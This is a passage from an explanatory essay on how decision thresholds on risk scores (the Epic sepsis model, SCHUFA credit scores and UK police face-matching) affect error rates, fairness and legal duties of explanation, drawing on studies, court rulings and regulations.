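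Even so, version 2 outperformed version 1, which ran silently on the same patients, in every system and at every threshold. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 across the four systems, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity was 7% to 14%. Version 2 therefore raised the PPV without catching fewer patients, which moving the threshold could not have done.

### What a score of 30 means

If each of the four systems set its alarm to catch 60% of cases, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger it at Michigan and OHSU but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A doctor who moved from Michigan to Emory would have to relearn what a score meant, even though the software had the same name and scale.

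A score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of sepsis in any of these places. At OHSU, 26% of the patients who ever reached 29 went on to develop sepsis during their stay. That group includes patients with much higher scores, so the risk for someone who peaks at 30 is probably lower. Dutta and colleagues tested the model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, and report that a score of 60 there didn't mean a 60% risk. At most half of the patients who triggered the alarm had sepsis, even at thresholds so high that few patients reached them.

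A single threshold can also produce very different results for different groups of patients within one hospital. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 at Tufts Medicine with a threshold of 25, which Epic had recommended for an initial evaluation. Among patients under 34, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis. Among those over 69, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 32%. Separate thresholds for each age group could make sensitivity more equal, but someone would then have to justify alerting staff to a young patient at a score that would not trigger an alert for an older one.

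### Counting patients or counting predictions

A reported PPV also depends on what researchers count. They can count each patient once and check whether those who ever crossed the threshold later developed sepsis, or they can count every prediction separately and check whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

A hypothetical patient's score stays above the threshold for the 24 hours before sepsis begins. This is one correct alarm if alarms are counted per patient. If every prediction is counted instead, a new score every 15 minutes produces 96 alarms. When a prediction is correct only if sepsis begins within four hours, the last 16 are correct and the other 80 are false alarms. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for 24 hours but who never develops sepsis adds one false alarm to the per-patient count and 96 to the per-prediction count.

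At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospitalisations. The PPV per patient was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. The PPV per prediction, for sepsis within eight hours, was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The researchers think the per-patient method overstates the alarm's performance, partly because it chooses which score to count using knowledge of when the sepsis began.

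Wong and colleagues found a similar gap. At OHSU, 26% of patients who crossed the threshold developed sepsis during their stay, but only 4% of the individual predictions above it came within 12 hours of sepsis, and 2% within four. If the hospital had quoted the 26%, a nurse who read "high risk" as a warning about the next few hours would greatly overestimate the danger.

Which figure is more useful depends on what staff do with the alarm. The per-patient figure is a fair guide for a team deciding whom to put on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but it would mislead a nurse who has to go to the bedside each time the alarm sounds. In the 2021 Michigan study, the per-patient PPV was 12%, or about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. But staff who rechecked patients at every alert would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, according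 to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

Hospitals often reduce the burden by muting further alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, although the PPV stayed low. However, Tuttle and colleagues found that with an eight-hour pause, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence the alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. The length of the pause is therefore another setting that affects whether staff get a warning, and the score does not reflect it.

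### Choosing what counts as sepsis

All these figures assume that researchers know who had sepsis. No single test can confirm it, so they apply a definition to the records afterwards. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters and checked its scores against three established definitions. The table gives the PPV at a threshold that balances sensitivity against false alarms under each definition.

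| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The patients and their scores were the same under every definition of sepsis, but fewer than half as many cases met the strictest definition as met the broadest. SEP-1 gave the best AUROC, while Sepsis-3 gave the best PPV, largely because more patients meet its criteria. A vendor and a critic could both quote correct figures from this table and appear to contradict each other.

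Part of the 2021 dispute was over how to define sepsis. Epic had developed version 1 to predict cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a doctor intervened. In remarks quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Singh said that billing varies between hospitals and that the model had in effect learned to predict sepsis when clinicians recognised it. Singh also said that Epic's analysis wasn't necessarily wrong, since the two sides had used different definitions. Some of the gap between Epic's AUROC and Michigan's 0.63 may therefore reflect that difference.

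For version 2, Epic switched to Sepsis-3, which requires organ dysfunction together with signs that doctors suspected an infection, such as an order for antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. This definition avoids the billing codes but still depends on what doctors do. If the model correctly flags a patient whom every doctor overlooks, no one orders antibiotics or a culture, and the alert counts as a false alarm. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They consider the second less serious in their study because the hospitals had already been using version 1 alerts and sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch.

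Before anyone chose a threshold, Epic and its researchers chose a definition of sepsis, which set which patients the model should learn to recognise. Even the part of the score that comes from data therefore depends on a human decision. A hospital that wants an alarm for a narrower condition, such as sepsis that needs intensive care, can't get one just by raising the threshold.

None of these tests shows whether the alarm saves lives. Dutta and colleagues discuss one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after an alert based on the Epic model was introduced. They warn that the study identified patients from billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led staff to record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert helped nobody.

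### US rules in late 2026

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies electronic record software. Since January 2025 it has required developers of certified software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, in what became known as an AI model card. They include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, the data it learned from and how well it performs. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a physician's blog, explains that a new rule called HTI-5 removes both requirements on 28 December 2026.

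ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considers algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects the whole rule, which also drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria, to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) had compared the model card to a nutrition label.

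Nonalgorithmic accepts that few doctors read the cards at the bedside, but argues that the real readers were the hospital committees that buy and supervise these tools. That seems right for a sepsis alarm. A night nurse doesn't need a description of the training data, but a committee choosing a threshold needs to know which definition of sepsis the model was trained on and whether a quoted PPV was calculated per patient or per prediction.

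Even the outgoing rule did little to reveal the threshold, because it applied to the software's developer and the hospital chooses the alert score. The items that Nonalgorithmic lists describe the tool and its performance, but they don't include the score at which a particular hospital's alarm sounds. A doctor could therefore read a complete card and still not know how cautious the local setting was.

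The FDA's role is less clear. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022, the FDA issued guidance whose examples of devices included software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. It revised the guidance in January 2026. The agency has authorised at least one sepsis prediction tool, which Dutta and colleagues cite. But according to Nonalgorithmic, many of the tools built into record software fall outside FDA review, so once HTI-5 takes effect, the discrimination rule will be the only federal safeguard for them.

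Local training further complicates the division of duties. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified version 2's structure and inputs, and the hospital group trained it on about 250,000 of its own encounters. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, as RAPS reports in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that they should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. A model that a vendor designs and a hospital trains doesn't clearly count as either a commercial device or a medical centre's own model.

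From 28 December, a hospital that wants the old disclosures will have to negotiate for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. It also advises them to monitor the tools themselves and record which alerts staff override. For the Epic alarm, each record would need to include the threshold and model version in use at the time. Otherwise a hospital that saw its false alarms rise couldn't tell whether its patients had changed or someone had moved the threshold.

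## Credit: the SCHUFA score and the bank's cut-off

Consumer credit works similarly to the sepsis alarm, where Epic supplies the score and the hospital picks the threshold. A credit agency estimates how likely a person is to repay, and a bank, phone company or landlord decides what likelihood to require. In Germany the best-known agency is SCHUFA, a private company that sells these estimates to businesses. For years, when people asked why they had been turned down, the bank told them their SCHUFA score was too low, and SCHUFA told them the bank had made the decision. Since 2023, European and German courts have been working out which of them owes the applicant an explanation.

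### A repayment probability and a profit margin

SCHUFA assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has. It expresses the result as a probability of repayment, so a score of 93% means a 7% risk of default.

Imagine a lender that earns 100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 900 on each default. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit on a loan is

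(1 − p) × 100 − p × 900 = 100 − 1,000p

The expected profit is positive as long as p is below 10%. The cost rule gives the same cut-off, since turning away a good borrower costs 100 and accepting a bad one costs 900. An applicant with a p of 7% brings an expected profit of 30 and gets the loan.

Then the lender's funding becomes more expensive, and it earns only 50 on a repaid loan. The expected profit is now 50 − 950p, which is positive only when p is below about 5.3%. Lending to the same applicant would now lose 16.50 on average, so the lender refuses. The applicant hasn't changed, and the agency's estimate is as accurate as before.

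The next table applies both limits to 1,000 invented applicants, of whom 600 have a default risk of 2%, 250 a risk of 7% and 150 a risk of 20%.

| | Lender earns 100, limit 10% | Lender earns 50, limit 5.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 850 | 600 |
| Refused | 150 | 400 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 30 | about 48 |
| PPV of a refusal | 20% | 12% |
| Expected profit | 55,500 | 18,600 |

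Four in five of the applicants refused at the first limit would have repaid, as would nearly nine in ten of those refused at the second. An applicant who reads a refusal as a judgment that they are unreliable has therefore misunderstood it. The lender is still acting sensibly, because keeping the 10% limit after its earnings fell would reduce its expected profit from 18,600 to 14,475.

High percentages add to the confusion. In conference slides on scoring, Blasek (2025) shows a person with a SCHUFA base score of 99.62%, which means a default risk of 0.38%. Someone with a score of 97% has a default risk of 3%, about eight times as high, though they might think they had done almost as well. A lender that earned 20 on a good loan and lost 980 on a bad one would set its limit at a default risk of 2% and refuse the person with 97%.

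The lender may be looking at a different score. Blasek's example also lists scores by industry: 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks, 9988 for mail order and 9986 for shops. The free disclosure contains the base score, and a paid one contains the industry scores. These shouldn't be read as percentages with the decimal point missing, because SCHUFA's tables list scores and repayment probabilities separately.

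Real lenders also look at income and existing debts, and they can charge a higher interest rate instead of refusing a loan. In the example, lending to the applicant with a 7% risk of default breaks even if the lender earns about 68 on a repaid loan. The cut-off therefore depends partly on the interest rate, which the lender also chooses.

### The ruling in OQ v Land Hessen

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and its business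 partners made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She sued, and the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already a "decision" under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU read this as a general ban with three exceptions. Such a decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation responsible, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. People subject to such decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

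SCHUFA's activity plainly counted as automated processing, and the CJEU considered the word "decision" broad enough to include a calculated creditworthiness score. On whether the score significantly affects the consumer, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

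The court's main practical reason was that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to give one but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

An obvious criticism is that SCHUFA doesn't set the cut-off. A 93% score leads to a loan at one margin and a refusal at another, and SCHUFA controls neither margin. The Wiesbaden finding also depends on the cut-off, since a score is "insufficient" only if it falls below a minimum the bank has chosen. A bank that applies its minimum strictly will refuse nearly everyone below it, whatever the minimum is. The finding therefore shows that banks follow their own rules about scores, but not that SCHUFA decides who gets credit.

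I think the criticism is right about who decides, but it doesn't address the point that only SCHUFA can explain why the score is 93%.

 

The ruling only partly closes the gap, because the bank alone can say why 93% was too low. The CJEU did not decide whether the bank's refusal is also an automated decision. If it is, the bank must explain it too, and its explanation could include the cut-off.

The ruling also makes SCHUFA's duties depend on what its customers do. One bank might automatically reject every applicant who scores below 95%, while another sends those applications to a loan officer who reads the payslips and often approves them. SCHUFA could send both banks the same score for the same person, and the score would be an automated decision only at the first bank.

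### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria adds

The second EU case, C-203/22, concerned a phone contract in Austria costing €10 a month. The operator refused the customer, CK, after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, CK's credit score was good.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", in the words of its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* says the agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to arrive at the person's solvency profile, but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must still give the information to the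 authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The judgment also suggests that an agency could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Whether that explanation would cover the phone company's cut-off depends on whether "result" means the score or the decision. An agency can say, "Without the unpaid bill, your score would have been 96% instead of 93%," without knowing anything about the phone company. But "Without the unpaid bill, you would have got the contract" is true only if the cut-off lies between those two scores, and only the phone company knows whether it does.

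The duty concerns how the agency arrived at a credit profile, so the first kind of statement seems to satisfy it. The court didn't order anyone to reveal a cut-off. This is a serious limitation for someone like CK, who was refused despite a good score. A list of weights can explain a bad score, but it wouldn't help CK much, because the operator might have set an unusually strict cut-off or relied on a different score from the one CK saw.

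### Proving that the score decided

The 2023 ruling applies only where a lender draws strongly on the score, so German courts began asking claimants to show that a lender had done so. In a case before the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg, 2025), a man demanded at least €5,000 in damages and an account of how the agency had calculated his scores. The regional court had dismissed his claim. The argument against him was that a score isn't an automated decision when the recipient treats it as one criterion among several. Three weeks later, the Munich court found no right to stop an agency's scoring unless the claimant could point to a decision that rested mainly on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

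Other courts ruled more favourably for claimants. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court ruling, required an agency to explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a defence. It also accepted that feeling powerless in the face of opaque processing can justify damages. VwGH (2026), a ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, tied the right to an explanation to the existence of an automated decision, and accepted that there is such a decision when a score plays a decisive role in what a third party decides.

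A refused applicant can rarely prove any of this, because the evidence is in the bank's files. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) took up the problem on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that SCHUFA had already sent the claimants their stored data and the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. Its tables included repayment probabilities and the types of data used, with the default risk attached to each. The claimants wanted to see the method behind the scores.

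The higher regional court in Dresden had largely agreed with the claimants. The BGH partly overturned those judgments, and the Dresden court must hear all four cases again, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The test is now whether a company based its decision about a contract mainly on the score, according to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026).

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), explains how the BGH made that test easier to meet. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows directly, courts will presume that the score caused the refusal. The applicant no longer needs the bank's internal records, and the other side must show that something else, such as a low income, was responsible.

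The presumption would help the applicant at 7% in the lending example, who was refused straight after being scored. SCHUFA would then have to explain how it arrived at 93%. But the same score was good enough before the lender's earnings fell, so even a full explanation of the score would not cover why the lender stopped accepting it.

Hubrig's own objection is that someone who wants to know how SCHUFA weighs their data has no claim to the fuller explanation until a loan or a flat has fallen through. This is a drawback because people could use the information earlier to correct errors or put off an application. SCHUFA presented the judgments as a victory.

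### Germany's new scoring rule

A new rule on scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, came into force on 20 November 2026, a month after the BGH's judgments. It replaces § 31. The Wiesbaden court had doubted that § 31 was a valid exception to the ban in Article 22. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had passed the new rule on 17 April as part of a wider act on consumer credit, as the law firm Noerr reports in *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026).

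The text appears in the Bundestag legal affairs committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). It permits automated decisions that use scores, subject to limits on the data used to calculate those scores. Nobody may calculate a score from a person's age, sex, name or address, from social network data, from payments into and out of bank accounts, or from specially protected data such as health records. Scoring minors is forbidden. The data must also be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method.

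Anyone who produces scores must, on request, tell a person

- which of their data and which criteria went into the score
- how the most influential criteria, and categories of criteria, are weighted against each other
- how much the particular probability value can tell a reader
- which scores they produced and who received them.

The list doesn't include the lender's cut-off. Under § 37a, only those who produce scores have to provide this information, so a bank that calculates its own scores must do so, but a bank that only buys them from SCHUFA doesn't have to. Parliament has therefore regulated the estimate in some detail but lets the lender set the threshold.

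A person can also contest a decision based on a score, give their side and have a human decide. This right may help more with the threshold than the disclosure list does. A SCHUFA employee can check whether a score of 93% is correct, but a bank employee can approve the loan even if 93% is below the bank's usual cut-off.

It is less clear when § 37a applies. On 26 November the country's data protection authorities published a joint position, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). In their view § 37a is only an exception to the ban in Article 22, so it applies directly only to automated decisions. Other scoring needs a legal basis elsewhere in the GDPR. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" should still consider the reasons behind the new limits when it weighs those interests against the person's.

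The duty to disclose weights, as worded, doesn't depend on a refusal, which would answer Hubrig's objection. But an agency could use the authorities' reading to reply that no automated decision has taken place yet, and the BGH's test would apply again. Courts will probably have to settle this.

The same act implements an EU directive that places a duty on lenders. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation, including the logic involved, and for a review by a person. The directive doesn't mention cut-offs by name, but it at least lets consumers question the lender, which knows the cut-off it applied.

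### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

In March 2026, SCHUFA announced a new score that uses twelve criteria instead of about 100 and that consumers are supposed to be able to calculate themselves. But *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found other models still in use, including a separate score for mortgages. Businesses can also get additional credit data on request. SCHUFA has rejected the charge that it is less open than it claims, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

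A simple public score makes it easier to find a mistake or see how much a missed payment lowers the score. It is less useful for predicting a bank's decision, because a person could recalculate all twelve criteria correctly and still not know whether the bank will use that score or another one, or what minimum it requires.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down a consumer to send an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, such as high card balances or a short credit history.

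A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender has used a credit agency's score. The lender must disclose the applicant's score, the main factors that lowered it and the range of possible scores. It must also name the agency and state that the agency didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA defended itself against OQ with much the same statement. In the US, however, the lender must also supply the reasons, so the applicant doesn't have to go back and forth between two companies to get them.

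The threshold can affect the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. Under one method that the official commentary on Regulation B accepts, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the minimum passing score, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. For example, an applicant might have 30 points for card balances and 40 for length of credit history. If people who just pass average 45 on each, the shortfalls are 15 and 5, so card balances are the main reason for refusal. If the lender raises its minimum and people who just pass now average 50 for balances and 65 for history, the shortfalls become 20 and 25. The main reason is then a short credit history, although the applicant's file hasn't changed.

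The notice doesn't have to include the minimum score or any change to it. An American lender whose earnings fell from 100 to 50 could refuse the applicant at 7% and correctly list high card balances as the main reason. The applicant might then spend a year paying off the cards without learning that the lender would have accepted the same balances a month earlier.

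## Police intelligence: the face-match threshold in the UK national database

British police can search a picture of an unknown suspect against about 19 million custody photos, which forces take of people they detain. The photos are in the Police National Database, an intelligence system that forces across the UK share. As with a bank's cut-off for a SCHUFA score, a threshold determines which scores count, in this case as possible matches. In 2024 police leaders raised this threshold after learning that the software was biased, then reversed the change a month later. They have since refused to say what the threshold is.

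### How a search produces a possible match

Software from Cognitec compares the suspect's picture, called the probe image, with the custody photos and scores how alike the faces are. It lists the closest matches for a trained operator to look at. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of this software for the Home Office (the UK's interior ministry), describes two settings that shape the list. One is the maximum number of photos on it. The other is the face-match threshold, the score a photo must exceed to appear. Without a threshold, even a search for someone who has never been in custody returns a full list of photos, none of which show the suspect.

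According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, facial recognition technology estimates how similar two faces are, and different people can look very similar. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance that two photos show the same person. The laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were in the range typical of two photos of one person. Scales also differ between products. The laboratory tested Cognitec's software at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, but a rival product it tested gave scores from about 1,000 to nearly 19,000.

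As with the sepsis alarm, the chance that a possible match is right also depends on what share of searches are for people who are in the database. If half of all searches are, 97% of those that return a result find the right person, at the error rates the laboratory measured for a threshold of 0.8. If only 2% of all searches are for people in the database, that figure drops to 43%.

### What the laboratory measured

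The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them in a collection of about 180,000 real custody photos, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer's photo was in the collection for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so its ranking was almost perfect for every group. Results differed between groups once the laboratory applied a threshold. In the table, the second column gives the share of searches that found the person when they were in the database. The other columns give the false-positive rate, which is the share of searches that returned somebody when the person wasn't in the database.

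| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Asian | Black | White | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

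At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was about 100 times as likely to return somebody as the same search for a white woman. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women, 0.1%, has an equally large standard error and may come from a single search. The gap between white people and the other two groups is much larger than chance would explain. The rate for Black men at 0.80 was only 0.4%, so averages by ethnicity also hide a large difference between the sexes.

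As the threshold falls, the ratio between the error rates for Black and white women shrinks, to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70. But the difference between the rates grows, from about 10 percentage points at 0.80 to 35 at 0.75 and 57 at 0.70. Someone could therefore play down the bias by quoting the ratio at 0.70, or stress it by quoting the ratio at 0.80, although far more searches go wrong at 0.70.

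The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test reports that at "the operational setting used by police" the software found the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database. It doesn't give the setting. On the laboratory's figures, a threshold of 0.85 is too high to reach 99%, so the setting was probably about 0.80 or lower. That would put the false-positive rate for Black women at roughly 10% or more. The Home Office says the software wrongly includes some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances".

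Real searches are harder than the test in two ways. The volunteers' photos were mostly clear, whereas police often have a frame of CCTV footage. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection, so each probe image has more chances to resemble a stranger. False positives at any given threshold should therefore be more common in practice than in the table, but the gap between groups could be narrower. A false match usually shows someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the probe image. Police arrest about 13 times as many white women as Black women, so the real database, unlike the test collection, probably contains many more potential lookalikes for a white woman than for a Black woman.

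### One threshold, different error rates

The software tended to give higher scores to pairs of photos showing two different Black women than to pairs showing two different white women, so more of the Black women's scores exceeded any given threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, the false-positive rate for white women was 14.9%. The threshold for Black women would have had to be about 0.79 to give the same rate. In that sense, a score of 0.75 is weaker evidence of a match for Black women than for white women.

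Separate thresholds could even out the rates, as they could for age groups with the sepsis alarm, but police would first have to assign a sex and an ethnicity to the unidentified person in the image.

Raising the threshold for everyone reduces false positives, but the software then misses some ethnic groups more often than others. At 0.90 it made no false matches and found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. It found 83% of the Black men. The laboratory considers that a missed match does little harm to the person in the picture, who is treated as absent from the database, but it could harm a victim whose attacker goes unidentified.

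False positives mainly affect people whose custody photos are in the database, since they may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. To see who these people would be, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match the people police arrest, about 69% of whom are white men and 1% Black women. It then looked at the top result of each search for someone who wasn't in the collection. The last two columns below are derived from its figures.

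| | Searches returning somebody | Black women among top results | White men among top results | Black women per 1,000 searches | White men per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 4% | 47% | 40 | 470 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 13% | 9% | 29% | 12 | 38 |

The threshold protected both groups, but it protected white men more, so Black women's share of the wrong results more than doubled. A Black woman with a custody photo is safer with the threshold than without it, although the system treats her less equally. The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance between groups more than the software's bias does.

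### The threshold goes up and comes down

Police have been able to run face searches in the national database for more than a decade, and the Home Office upgraded the software in 2021. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that the Home Office found seven times as many correct matches as before in its own 2022 tests. It also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between ethnic groups.

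In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned an independent laboratory to test the system. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found the system more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced this bias.

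The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The NPCC reversed its decision the following month. In its documents, the NPCC credits the higher threshold with reducing bias by race, age and sex, but records "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

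The police have a serious case for the lower threshold. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, so at those rates the change would have removed possible matches from about 10,500 of them. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* gives the example of Phillip Thompson, who admitted burgling 79 properties after a search identified him. If a higher threshold had removed the match, some of his victims might never have learned who burgled them. An operator may need only a minute to check a wrong photo on a list, and the cost rule justifies a low threshold when false alarms do little harm.

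Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches use up police time. The cost rule doesn't settle the matter in the forces' favour either, because a false alarm does more than take up a minute of the operator's time. The person in the photo may have to account for their movements to a detective, a burden that doesn't fall on the forces that asked for the lower threshold.

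### What the lost leads could have been

A "possible match" can be the right person or a stranger, and the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Two invented sets of figures, each for 1,000 searches, would produce the same fall.

| | Clear pictures, few targets in the database | Poor pictures, many targets in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for someone in the database | 150 | 500 |
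| Lower threshold: right person found | 150 | 460 |
| Lower threshold: only wrong people returned | 410 | 100 |
| Higher threshold: right person found | 140 | 140 |
| Higher threshold: only wrong people returned | 0 | 0 |
| Right people lost by raising the threshold | 10 | 320 |

In the first column, the higher threshold lost the police forces almost nothing of value, and most of their earlier leads had pointed to the wrong people. In the second, it made the software miss more than two-thirds of the suspects it had been finding.

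The laboratory's results resemble the first column. On its clear photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the rate of finding the right person by only 1.6 percentage points, and at 0.85 the differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant. But true matches may score lower when pictures are blurred or badly lit, so the second column could describe CCTV more accurately. The laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

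Comparing the number of confirmed identifications before and after the change would have answered the question. The figure Wilding and Boffey found in the NPCC's documents doesn't measure confirmed identifications, and it rises when the software returns more wrong matches. A force judging the system by that figure would always prefer a lower threshold.

### Who knew, and who knows the number

The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered the increase in the match threshold and then reversed it. Cognitec built the software and the Home Office bought it, but neither appears to have made the decision in 2024. The police chiefs knew about the bias when they made that decision.

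The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias more than a year later. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had heard about it only the week before. She called this disappointing, given the office's "regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". The Home Office had published the laboratory's report on 4 December.

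The Home Office and the NPCC both refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The public can therefore see the error rates at five thresholds but doesn't know which threshold is in use. People whose photos are in the database can't tell whether a search for a stranger of their own group has a 1% or a 70% chance of returning somebody, even in the laboratory's easier conditions. Publishing the threshold would probably not help criminals, who can't do much about the score that a CCTV picture receives.

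### New software

Unlike a change of threshold, better software can reduce both kinds of error at once, as version 2 of the Epic sepsis model did. The Home Office has chosen replacement software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and a nearly identical collection of custody photos, and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

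When the person was in the collection, their photo scored between 3,981 and 18,922. When they weren't, the highest-scoring photo of someone else scored between 1,077 and 3,051. The two ranges don't overlap, so any threshold between them, such as 3,500, gives no missed matches and no false matches for any group.

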